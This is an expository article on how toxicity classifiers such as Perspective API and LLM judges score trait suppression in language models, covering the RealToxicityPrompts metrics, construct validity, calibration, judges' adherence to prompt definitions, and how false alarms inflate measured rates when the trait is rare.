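# Toxicity classifiers and LLM judges as measuring instruments for trait suppression

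## How automated scorers grade the suppression of a trait

Language models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the web, and pick up unwanted behaviour such as insulting people, writing slurs, or agreeing with whatever a user claims, which researchers call sycophancy. Trait suppression is any intervention meant to make a model show such a trait less often. To test an intervention, researchers have the model write many texts with and without it and compare how often the trait appears. They seldom read all the texts themselves. Instead, a separate automated system, called a scorer, grades each one, and the main result of a suppression paper is usually a count or an average of those grades.

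Developers can suppress a trait at several stages. Before training, they can remove unwanted text from the data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) dropped web documents that a toxicity classifier had scored above a cutoff, and their strictest cutoff kept 22% of the documents. Developers can also fine-tune a trained model. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI's GPT-2 further on non-toxic text. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin (2026) used reinforcement learning to reduce sycophancy, with separate reward terms for resisting pressure and for getting the facts right. Decoding rules change how words are chosen without changing the model. The crudest rule that Gehman and colleagues tried gives every word on a list of profanities a probability of zero. Steering changes the model's internal activations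 while it writes, typically by adding a fixed vector that points away from the trait.

Researchers use automated scorers mainly because there is so much text to grade. The best-known toxicity benchmark has about 100,000 prompts and calls for 25 continuations of each, or 2.5 million texts for a single model. For their human evaluation, Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 texts per setting and had at least three annotators rate each. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) add in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that human annotation is increasingly expensive and that reading highly toxic material can do annotators lasting psychological harm. Still, Welbl and colleagues treat an automatic score as only a first, low-cost indication. In their view, human judgement must ultimately define the benefit of a suppression method, because what matters is how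 the model affects people.

### The kinds of scorer

A toxicity classifier is a model, trained on human-labelled text, that scores how likely a text is to be toxic, usually between 0 and 1. Researchers have most often used Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 to help moderators of comment sections and will close on 31 December 2026. It gives a short text a toxicity score, along with scores for narrower attributes such as insult and threat. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The score measures the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, not how toxic it is, so a text at 0.7 isn't necessarily more toxic than one at 0.5, as Welbl and colleagues point out. To count toxic texts, researchers pick a threshold, most often 0.5, and treat every text that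 scores above it as toxic.

Open classifiers do the same job on the researcher's own computer. The most used is Detoxify, from the company Unitary. Jigsaw released labelled comments for three public competitions between 2018 and 2020, and Unitary trained a model on each set. According to the model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, up to ten annotators rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic, with the same test of whether it would drive someone out of a discussion. Detoxify is therefore less independent of Perspective than its separate name suggests. The copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face also give different results from the Detoxify library, according to the card, so a paper that names only "Detoxify" does not fully identify the scorer.

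A classifier trained on labelled examples learns the definition of the trait from the labels. It never receives the rules that the annotators followed, so changing those rules means training it again. Guard models can take the definition as part of their input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a language model that takes a written policy and the text to classify under it, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Changing the definition only requires rewriting the policy. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two other open guard models, also take the definition as a prompt. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model's reasoning takes time and computing power.

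A guard model is in effect an LLM judge with specialised training. More generally, a researcher can give any capable language model a text and a definition or rubric, and ask for a verdict. Researchers use this method to grade traits that have no classifier. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the judge receives a user's message and the model's response and picks one of three labels: sycophancy if the response adopts the user's premise, rejection if it disputes the premise, and neither if it is neutral, evasive, off topic or a refusal. The third label matters for suppression because a method that only taught the model to dodge the question would lower the share of sycophantic answers without producing more corrections. A reader would have to look at all three counts to notice this.

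*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) applies the same method to four personas (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), each with its own judge prompt. Another judge prompt, shared by all four, scores whether the output is coherent. A coherence check is necessary because a model that outputs gibberish shows very little of any trait.

### The RealToxicityPrompts protocol

Most toxicity results derive from a procedure that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. It measures how readily a model produces toxic text when completing a sentence someone else started.

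1. The researchers took sentences from a large collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored them with Perspective. Because toxic sentences are rare online, they sampled 25,000 from each quarter of the score range, 100,000 in all.
2. They cut each sentence in half and kept the first half as a prompt. A prompt that itself scored above 0.5 went into the toxic group, which has about 22,000 members; the other 77,000 or so are non-toxic.
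3. The model under test writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). The continuations differ because the model draws every token at random from the likeliest candidates.
4. Perspective scores each continuation on its own, without the prompt.
5. The researchers compute summary metrics separately for the toxic and the non-toxic prompts. The second group shows whether a model turns toxic unprovoked.

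Three metrics are in common use. Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest score among a prompt's continuations and averages these maxima over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation reaches the threshold. Both come from Gehman and colleagues. Toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that the scorer classifies as toxic, comes from HELM, a benchmark that compares many language models and draws five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts. (There is a small untidiness at the threshold itself. Pozzobon and colleagues noticed that the 2020 paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic and that its code does not.)

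The three metrics can differ widely on the same texts. Suppose prompt A's four continuations score 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, and prompt B's score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The maxima are 0.6 and 0.4, so expected maximum toxicity is 0.50. One of the two prompts has a continuation above 0.5, so toxicity probability is 1/2. One of the eight continuations is above 0.5, so toxic fraction is 1/8. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 doubles toxicity probability to 1 and toxic fraction to 1/4, but doesn't change expected maximum toxicity, which uses no threshold.

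The number of continuations matters just as much. If every continuation has the same independent chance p of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one of k does so is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 25 continuations per prompt, a p of 2.6% is enough to produce GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts, so that figure does not mean that about half of its output is toxic. With three continuations, the same p would give a toxicity probability of about 0.08. Prompts differ in how often they lead to toxic output, so the actual average p behind the 0.48 must be somewhat higher than 2.6%. Toxicity probabilities based on different numbers of continuations are therefore not comparable, even with an identical scorer.

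Gehman and colleagues used the protocol to compare several ways of suppressing toxicity in GPT-2. Part of their results:

| GPT-2 with | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| a filter on profane words | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
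| further training on non-toxic text | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| PPLM | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

On non-toxic prompts, further training cut toxicity probability by about half but expected maximum toxicity by little more than a quarter, so how effective the method looks depends on the metric. PPLM (plug-and-play language models), which steers the hidden activations with the help of a small toxicity classifier, has a lead that should also be treated with some caution. According to the paper's text, the researchers drew only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM because it was so slow, although the caption of their results table gives 25 for every method. If 10 is right, PPLM had fewer chances to produce a toxic continuation. Assuming each continuation is equally likely to be toxic, untouched GPT-2's toxicity probability would drop from 0.48 to about 0.23 with 10 continuations, which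 is most of the way to PPLM's 0.17.

### Who uses which scorer

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) identified 241 papers that use or study Perspective by searching three bibliographic databases and following up citations. Of these, 61 use it to grade language models by labelling their outputs or, in some adversarial tests, their inputs. Another 29 use it to filter training data, 83 use it as a baseline for other detectors, 50 are social-science studies of online discussion, and 18 critique the tool itself. One author sorted the papers by hand, and a language model used as a cross-check agreed on the type of use in 80% of cases, so the total is more reliable than the breakdown by use.

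Those counts cover only papers, not what companies did internally. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used Perspective both to evaluate their models and to reduce harmful training data. She was describing her own product, but Hartmann and colleagues list technical reasons for its spread. It is free, responds in a tenth of a second, and returns a single number without requiring any preparation of the text. Once RealToxicityPrompts and HELM included Perspective, anyone comparing a new method with older ones also had a reason to use it.

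Recent suppression papers vary more in their choice of scorer. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) still uses Perspective, and rescores all the older methods because the service changes over time. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) samples 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts but replaces Perspective with an open classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, also use a RoBERTa classifier and report how much its score changes when they steer the model. They use two LLM judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to assess whether the steered model still follows instructions as well as the unsteered one. These papers are too few to show how common each choice has become, but they do show that readers can no longer infer from "evaluated on RealToxicityPrompts"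 which scorer produced the numbers.

Papers also use the same metric name for different quantities. *GAPS* (2026), another steering paper, uses "toxicity rate" for the share of continuations labelled toxic, which HELM calls toxic fraction. *Test-Time Detoxification* uses the term for the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion among three, which is toxicity probability with k = 3. However, it samples at a very low temperature, which makes the three completions of a prompt nearly alike, so its figure is probably closer to a toxic fraction than the definition implies.

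### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

The discussion so far assumes that the scorer's verdicts are correct. To check them, researchers need a reference standard, normally human judgement. The true rate is the share of outputs that show the trait by that standard. Three terms describe how a scorer performs against it. Sensitivity is the share of texts with the trait that the scorer flags. Specificity is the share of texts without the trait that the scorer does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged texts that actually show the trait.

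Suppose a human reader checks the same eight toy continuations. The one that scored 0.6 is a friendly sentence with a swear word in it, the one that scored 0.4 is a politely worded insult, and the other six are harmless. The true rate and the toxic fraction are then both 1/8. Yet the scorer missed the only toxic text, so its sensitivity is 0. It flagged one of the seven harmless texts, so its specificity is 6/7, and its precision is 0 because it flagged nothing else. A filter on swear words would reduce the toxic fraction to zero and leave the insult in place. In larger samples, false positives and false negatives rarely cancel exactly, and a short formula relates the observed rate to the true rate through sensitivity and specificity.

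Papers more often give a single figure for agreement with people. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 texts written by GPT-2 and found 80% agreement with Perspective, compared with 88% on 100 web documents written by people. The sample is small, the judges were three of the paper's own authors, and an agreement figure doesn't separate missed toxicity from false alarms. A scorer that flagged nothing would reach 80% agreement on any sample in which a fifth of the texts were toxic.

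## Whether the score measures the trait that was to be suppressed

A scorer can match human annotators perfectly, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 1, and still measure the wrong thing if the annotators used a different definition of toxicity from the researcher's. Social scientists call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures the property it is meant to capture.

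Hartmann and colleagues divide measurement into two steps. Researchers start with a concept, which is a broad and often disputed notion such as toxic language, and narrow it to a construct, an explicit definition of what they will count. They then build an instrument to detect the construct. For a classifier, the instrument includes the annotation instructions, the labelled texts, the trained model and the threshold. Either step can fail. A definition that covers only rudeness misses a courteous argument for taking the vote away from a minority, and more labels or a larger model can't fix this because they can improve only the instrument. A sound definition is also of little use if the annotators receive instructions that differ from it.

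### Perspective's definition and its labels

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude and likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, however, annotators could label a comment toxic if it met either condition. The instructions that Welbl and colleagues gave their own annotators, lightly adapted from Jigsaw's, are similarly loose. They describe very toxic text as very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful, "or otherwise very likely to make a user leave". "Otherwise" could imply that the insults must also be likely to drive people away, but the instructions don't tell annotators to check this.

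The labels cover more text than the definition because they include comments that are rude or drive people away, not just comments that meet both conditions. For example, an annotator may find an enthusiastic sentence with a swear word rude even if it drives nobody away.

The condition about leaving is also doubtful in itself. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, and an observational study in which toxic Twitter conversations grew larger reply trees. They conclude that the same content repels some readers and engages others. This evidence is somewhat indirect, because a person can leave one discussion and still spend longer on the site, and a few people who keep arguing can produce a large reply tree. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, by Kumar,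 Kelley and colleagues, gives more direct evidence that toxicity depends on the reader. Its survey of 17,280 people found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. A single score per text does not show these differences. When a language model completes half a sentence from a web page, there is no discussion for anyone to leave, so an annotator has to imagine one.

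Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes the score as based on the perceived impact that a text may have in a conversation, but the classifier receives only the text, without the speaker, target or preceding messages needed to judge that impact. Welbl and colleagues instruct annotators to rate the continuation "in nice houses" as toxic when it follows the prompt "Poor people don't deserve to live", because it extends the prompt's message. The RealToxicityPrompts protocol sends Perspective only the words "in nice houses". Some of the disagreement between people and the classifier therefore arises because they are judging different things, and a better classifier would not remove it.

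Perspective may also score only the first 501 characters of a text. Hartmann and colleagues report this limit, citing a 2023 paper by Talas and Hutchings, and say that Jigsaw's documentation omits it. A 20-token continuation fits within the limit, but a chatbot's answer of several paragraphs does not, so an insult in its last paragraph would not affect the score. The limit is hard to reconcile with a guide to Perspective on the site Modsys, which says the service can return a separate score for every sentence of a longer comment. Researchers can test for the limit while the service is still running by adding an insult to the end of a long harmless text.

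### What a score of 0.7 means

Welbl and colleagues call Perspective's scores calibrated and read them as the probability that a text is toxic, while Hartmann and colleagues call them uncalibrated. Both descriptions are defensible because calibration depends on the collection of texts. A scorer is calibrated on a collection if 70% of the texts it scores at 0.7 are toxic, and likewise for every other score. Hartmann and colleagues, citing Jigsaw's release notes, report that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic. In that dataset, 70% of the texts scored at 0.7 may well be toxic, but the percentage is lower in a collection where toxic text is rarer.

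Bayes' rule shows how much less. Let π be the share of toxic texts in the new collection, and suppose that toxic and harmless texts there receive the same spread of scores as the toxic and harmless texts in Jigsaw's balanced dataset. The probability that a text with score s is toxic is then

sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)).

| Score | Half of texts toxic | 10% toxic | 2% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 2% |
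| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 16% |

A score of 0.5 therefore leaves the probability that a text is toxic where it was before anyone scored it. A text is more likely toxic than not only if its score exceeds 1 − π, where π is the share of texts in the collection that are toxic. If a tenth of the texts are toxic, the score must exceed 0.9. The usual threshold of 0.5 marks the point at which toxicity becomes more likely than not only if half the texts are toxic.

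There is also some confusion about what the probability means. The Modsys guide explains that a score of 0.9 means nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic, but it also describes the model as uncertain about comments that score between 0.3 and 0.7. Agreement among readers and the model's certainty are different properties. A comment could score 0.5 because readers split evenly over it, even if the classifier reliably identifies it as divisive, or because it contains slang absent from the classifier's training data, even if readers all agree about it. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the score tracks neither annotator agreement nor severity, and that a successor to Perspective should return a score that reflects how far people agree.

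In suppression research, it is safer to treat the scores as uncalibrated. Converting a score into a probability requires π, the share of toxic text in the model's output, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. The ranking of texts is less affected, because adjusting for a different π never moves a lower-scoring text above a higher-scoring one.

Such a scale has no natural threshold, and users have chosen very different ones. Coral, a comment tool for newsrooms, sets its default at 0.8. Welbl and colleagues consider 0.7 to 0.9 advisable for moderation but used cutoffs between 0.05 and 0.2 to filter training data. The right choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, so a threshold that suits a newsroom may not suit a study of model output. An arbitrary threshold can also exaggerate an effect. If 10% of texts are toxic, moving a text from 0.55 to 0.45 lowers its probability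 of being toxic only from about 12% to 8%, but with a threshold of 0.5 the text no longer counts as toxic at all. Expected maximum toxicity uses no threshold, but it can also misrepresent the size of an effect. It treats a drop from 0.9 to 0.8 as equal to a drop from 0.2 to 0.1, although with the same 10% of texts toxic, the first lowers the probability by about 19 percentage points and the second by less than two.

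### From forum comments to model output

Jigsaw trained Perspective on the kind of reader comments it was meant to help moderate. Welbl and colleagues point out that applying it to a language model's output goes beyond its training domain and intended purpose.

The standard protocol, which scores continuations of 20 tokens, makes the score a less accurate measure of toxicity. Welbl and colleagues found that 20 tokens can be too little text to judge toxicity. Cutting after a fixed number of tokens can also split a word, so that "assistance" becomes "ass" and triggers the classifier. They repeated their evaluation with continuations of up to 100 tokens, each trimmed back to its last complete sentence, and report that human ratings and automatic scores tended to agree better on longer text. They describe the overall results as similar, and the ranking of their data filters on non-toxic prompts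 didn't change, but the measured benefit of filtering did. With 20 tokens, the strictest filter cut toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.17 (61%). With the longer, trimmed texts, it cut it from 0.37 to 0.04 (89%). Because length and trimming changed together, it is unclear from these figures how much of the difference came from split words.

Scores can fail more badly when researchers use them to measure a related but different construct. Hartmann and colleagues report a 2025 study by Gervais and colleagues, who compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human coding of political incivility. The highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, was 0.33, so no threshold could bring both above 0.33. If the two were equal, two-thirds of the flagged tweets would be civil and two-thirds of the uncivil ones would go unflagged. Flagging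 every tweet would give an F1 of 0.33 if a fifth of them were uncivil.

This result shows that a toxicity score is a bad substitute for a measure of political incivility, not that Perspective is equally poor at detecting toxic forum comments. Hartmann and colleagues found the same substitution in research on hate speech and on the safety of language models, often with no acknowledgement that the score had been built for something else. A suppression paper also makes this substitution when it concludes from a lower toxicity score that the model is "safer", since a model can give dangerous medical advice in very polite language.

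Existing benchmarks don't settle the question either. Hartmann and colleagues note that toxicity benchmarks usually take their labels from the annotation scheme behind Perspective's own training data. A high score on such a benchmark shows that the classifier learned the scheme, but is no evidence that the scheme captures toxicity.

### Whether a judge follows the definition in its prompt

An LLM judge may avoid most of these difficulties, because the researcher can write the definition into the prompt, require both conditions to hold, and include the conversation. This helps only if the judge applies that definition.

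*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 judges. Ten were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were fine-tuned for safety classification: Llama Guard 4, Nemotron Safety Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. In the main experiments, each judge read a safety policy and a user's request to a chatbot, then classified the request as safe or unsafe. The policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. It generally treated neutral information about these subjects as low severity, which counted as safe, and other content as high severity, which counted as unsafe.

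Human annotators had recorded each request's category and severity separately, so the researchers could change the policy and derive the new correct answers from the existing annotations. They used 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, and 194 English requests containing slang or references to events from after July 2024, around when many judges' training data ends. They also drew 1,000 examples from Sorry-Bench, a public benchmark in which the judge decides whether a model complied with an unsafe request.

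One set of experiments added context, such as an explanation of a slang term, without changing the policy. On the English requests with new terms, the explanations raised the judges' F1 by 0.06 on average. On the multilingual requests, they brought no consistent benefit, and judges kept more than 70% of their verdicts. Unrelated explanations made little difference to accuracy on either set. Judges changed their verdicts more often on requests with rarer words, which suggests that they use context mainly when a request contains unfamiliar words. But keeping a verdict was often correct, because the explanation didn't change the right answer, and a judge that had already interpreted the term correctly had no reason to change its verdict. The context experiments alone are therefore weak evidence that judges are rigid.

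Changing the definition in the prompt produced much stronger evidence than removing it. Removing it changed accuracy by only about 0.02, which could simply mean that the standard definition matches what the judges learned in training. Alloula and colleagues therefore wrote two variants that departed from it. One classed all mentions of self-harm as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. The other classed any mention of the five subjects as unsafe, including a request for self-harm support resources. On the multilingual requests, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow these variants. They changed about 5% on average, including any changes in the wrong direction, so they made at most a third of the required changes.

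To test whether the judges were just bad at following unusual instructions, the researchers declared any mention of a ball sport unsafe and everything else safe. Most judges applied this policy to a set of sports texts with more than 95% accuracy, although Llama Guard and Nemotron did much worse. The researchers then applied the same policy to the multilingual requests, none of which mentioned sport, so every request counted as safe. Most judges complied, but the Claude models, Tiny Aya (a small model from Cohere) and Nemotron got more than 15% wrong. Most of the judges could therefore follow a new definition that was unrelated to their safety training, but had trouble with one that contradicted it.

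Alloula and colleagues also removed the word "unsafe" and asked the judges to sort requests into categories 1 and 2 under the same rules. On the multilingual requests, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new definitions as before. Their accuracy didn't improve in every case. The figures below are balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing would score 50%.

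| Multilingual data | Safe or unsafe | Category 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe; requests only | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Any mention unsafe; requests only | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Any mention unsafe; requests with the model's answers | 68.4% | 49.4% |

In the last row, the judges did no better than chance after relabelling. Some of the improvement in the first row may come from clearer layout, because the category prompt, unlike the ordinary prompt, set out the rule for each subject line by line. Neutral labels are worth trying, but a researcher would need to check them against human verdicts for the particular task.

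How closely a judge followed new definitions was fairly stable across both variants, with GPT-5.2 among the most adaptable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. This adaptability was not reliably related to agreement with human labels under the standard definition, so a judge chosen for high human agreement may still fail to apply an unusual definition.

The study is a limited guide to suppression research because it tested judgements of safety, not of toxicity or sycophancy. Its strongest judges also date from 2025, so newer models may do better. Alloula and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Weng and colleagues in which some of four judges did adapt to a change from a strict to a lenient policy. Still, there is good reason to expect a similar problem with toxicity, because developers train their models extensively on what counts as abusive. A judge may do better with a trait its developer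 never trained it to recognise, such as a fondness for nautical metaphors. Researchers can easily check whether a judge follows the definition in the prompt by deleting it, or reversing part of it, and counting how many verdicts change. If almost none do, the results reflect the judge's existing concept of the trait rather than the paper's definition.

### When a rough proxy is good enough

Welbl and colleagues criticise automatic scores but defend their use in narrowly focused research, such as work on steering methods. Their own results give this defence some support. Across the methods they tested, average Perspective scores mostly rose and fell with average human ratings, and the methods that lowered the scores also reduced toxicity as judged by the annotators. The scores alone would have ranked the methods in roughly the same order as the human ratings.

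A scorer that can't measure toxicity accurately can still show which of two sets of outputs is more toxic, if its mistakes affect both equally. Suppose a scorer counts every swear word as toxic, and a researcher uses it to compare two strengths of one steering vector on the same prompts. If harmless swearing is equally common in both sets of outputs, the mistake inflates both rates by the same amount and the ranking is still correct. The same holds for an LLM judge that applies a fixed definition of toxicity, provided that its definition overlaps enough with the researcher's. Neither scorer could show that steering made the model "40% less toxic", because that figure depends on the threshold, the length of the text and the unknown number of mistakes.

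The defence is much weaker when the methods remove different kinds of text. A profanity filter and a method that teaches a model not to demean people could lower the score by the same amount, the filter mostly by deleting harmless swearing. A model could also lower its score by not mentioning gay people, because classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of text that names them. In such comparisons the scorer's mistakes favour one method over the other, and people have to read a sample of each method's outputs to find out which.

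## Why false alarms dominate once the trait is rare

As a suppression method succeeds, a larger share of a scorer's flags are false alarms, even if the scorer applies the right definition and its error rates stay the same. When a model rarely writes toxic text, the scorer has few toxic outputs to flag correctly and many harmless ones it could flag by mistake.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

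The observed rate is the share of outputs that the scorer flags. Let π be the true rate. Toxic texts make up a share π of the output, and the scorer flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Harmless texts make up the other 1 − π, and the scorer flags a fraction of them equal to 1 − specificity, its false-alarm rate. Adding the two gives

observed rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

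Suppose a scorer has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, and a model writes 2,000 toxic texts in every 10,000. The scorer flags 1,600 of the toxic texts and 240 of the 8,000 harmless ones, so the observed rate is 18.4% and 87% of the flags are correct. A suppression method then cuts the toxic texts to 100. The scorer flags 80 of them and 297 of the 9,900 harmless texts, so the observed rate is 3.8% and only 21% of the flags are correct. The observed rate has fallen only about fivefold, although the method reduced toxic texts twentyfold.

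| True rate | Observed rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.4% | 87% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 75% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 58% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 3% |
| 0% | 3.0% | 0% |

With this scorer, false alarms outnumber correct flags once the true rate drops below 3.6%. The error in the observed rate also changes direction as the true rate falls. The scorer undercounts at a true rate of 20%, where it misses 400 toxic texts and wrongly flags 240 harmless ones, but it overcounts at 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. It puts the crossover, where misses and false alarms cancel out, at (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 13% here. A study that starts above the crossover and ends below it understates the initial rate and overstates the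 final one, so the suppression method looks weaker than it is.

At a true rate of 1%, a scorer that caught every toxic text would raise precision only from 21% to 25%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 3% to 0.3% would raise it to 73%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of content to estimate how often users see material that breaks the site's rules. The team calculates that if 0.1% of views go to such material, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. They therefore tune their prompts to produce as few false alarms as possible while keeping sensitivity acceptable.

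*AILuminate* (2025), which describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, draws the opposite conclusion from the same rarity. Because safety-trained models seldom give unsafe answers, its designers wanted evaluators that miss as few of them as possible. That makes sense for finding unsafe answers that people will then inspect, but Pinterest's choice is better for estimating how common unsafe answers are.

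### The floor under measured rates

If a model never writes anything toxic, the formula reduces to 1 − specificity, or 3% in the example. Suppression cannot bring the expected observed rate below this level unless it also changes the scorer's errors. A sample can still have a lower rate by chance. Out of 1,000 harmless texts, the scorer will flag 30 on average, but usually between about 20 and 40.

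False alarms make strong suppression methods hard to tell apart. If the trait is actually present in 0.5% of one method's texts and 0.1% of another's, the scorer flags 3.4% and 3.1%. A researcher would need about 52,000 texts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, compared with about 3,000 with a perfect scorer.

A scorer can't produce more false alarms than flags, so its flag rate provides a quick check on its published false-alarm rate. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) compared their automated evaluator with human labels and found that it wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. At those rates, it would flag 37.9% of responses from even a perfectly safe model. Yet across the eight models in the benchmark, it flagged only 11.08% of responses to unmodified prompts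 and 18.65% of responses to adversarial ones. It must have raised false alarms far less often on the benchmark's responses than on the human-labelled set, so the error rates measured on that set don't carry over to the benchmark. Maple and colleagues treat the absolute rates as imprecise and rely on relative grades.

A very low observed rate does not prove success either, because the scorer may be missing the trait. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an LLM judge that monitored automated agents handling customer transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. In one case the judge flagged nothing, and according to the paper, such a result puts no limit on the true rate without human labels. Setting a limit requires knowing the judge's sensitivity. If human checks on comparable texts had established a sensitivity of 20%, zero flags in 1,000 texts would make a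 true rate above about 1.5% unlikely.

### Taking the worst of 25 outputs

False alarms inflate toxicity probability much more than toxic fraction, because toxicity probability counts a prompt as toxic if even one of its 25 continuations is flagged. With a false-alarm rate of 3% and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.97^25, or 53%. A model that produced no toxic text would therefore have a toxicity probability of 0.53 but a toxic fraction of only 0.03.

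In the running example, if all prompts are equally risky, reducing the true rate from 20% to 1% lowers the true toxicity probability from 99.6% to 22%. The probability measured by the scorer falls only from 99.4% to 62%. The scorer has correctly flagged at least one output in only about three in ten of the prompts it still counts as toxic. A scorer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.04% to keep false alarms from affecting more than 1% of harmless prompts.

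Expected maximum toxicity has the same weakness. If 24 of a prompt's continuations score 0.05 and a harmless 25th scores 0.90, the prompt counts as 0.90 in the average.

In practice, false alarms often cluster by prompt, because continuations of one prompt tend to share its subject and vocabulary. The same number of false alarms therefore affects fewer prompts than it would if errors were independent. If the scorer flagged either all of a prompt's harmless continuations or none, a 3% false-alarm rate would affect 3% of prompts. The real figure will lie somewhere between that and the 53% expected from independent errors.

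Published results show that Perspective can do much better than the scorer in the example. Welbl and colleagues report a toxicity probability of only 0.01 on non-toxic prompts for their most heavily detoxified models. The share of continuations flagged can't exceed the toxicity probability, so Perspective flagged at most about 1% of those models' continuations, and perhaps as few as 0.04% if the flags were spread evenly. Precision may still have been poor, because the true rate of toxicity may have been even lower.

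Tests of adversarial prompts against a model's safeguards often use the same kind of metric, counting an attack as successful if a judge flags any response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such verdicts with more than 6,000 human labels. It found that when an attack method draws very many responses, a single flagged response is weak evidence that the model produced anything harmful, and it recommends collecting several flagged responses before declaring success. In the running example, requiring two flags among the 25 continuations would reduce the share of harmless prompts counted as toxic from 53% to 17%, but it would also miss prompts that had produced only one toxic continuation.

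*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a related result for automatic checkers of mathematical solutions. Among problems where only one solution in N passes the check, the expected share of passing solutions that are wrong rises with N. The same formula applies to toxicity flags. With a 3% false-alarm rate and perfect sensitivity, a lone flag among five continuations is false about 12% of the time, and a lone flag among 25 is false about 74% of the time. These figures assume that the prompt's long-run flag rate matches the observed rate of one in five or one in 25.

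### What people found in the high-scoring texts

Welbl and colleagues showed this effect in a 2021 evaluation of a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They filtered its training data, steered it with PPLM, and filtered its output, using these methods alone and in combination. The output filter used a separate classifier to score up to four candidate continuations. It returned the first with a very low score, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none qualified. The strongest combinations cut toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.01. At such low values, the researchers wondered whether further improvements in an imperfect classifier's scores still meant anything.

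The researchers therefore turned to human ratings of 300 continuations per setting. They dropped the few "not sure" ratings, combined "toxic" and "very toxic", and averaged the votes. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when annotators agree only at chance level and 1 when they always agree, was 0.49 for the original model and 0.48 across all models. The human ratings were a noisy reference standard, partly because the instructions did not specify how to treat satire, quotations of toxic text and neutral reports of crime.

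Average human and automatic scores fell together, but among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, annotators found far fewer toxic than the scores implied. This gap generally grew with the strength of the intervention. After strong detoxification, most of these high-scoring texts were false positives. They included a description of a refreshing pale ale, scored at 0.90, and an advertisement for a ten-week course in double bass and bassoon, scored at 0.95. Harmless mentions of gay people were also disproportionately common among them.

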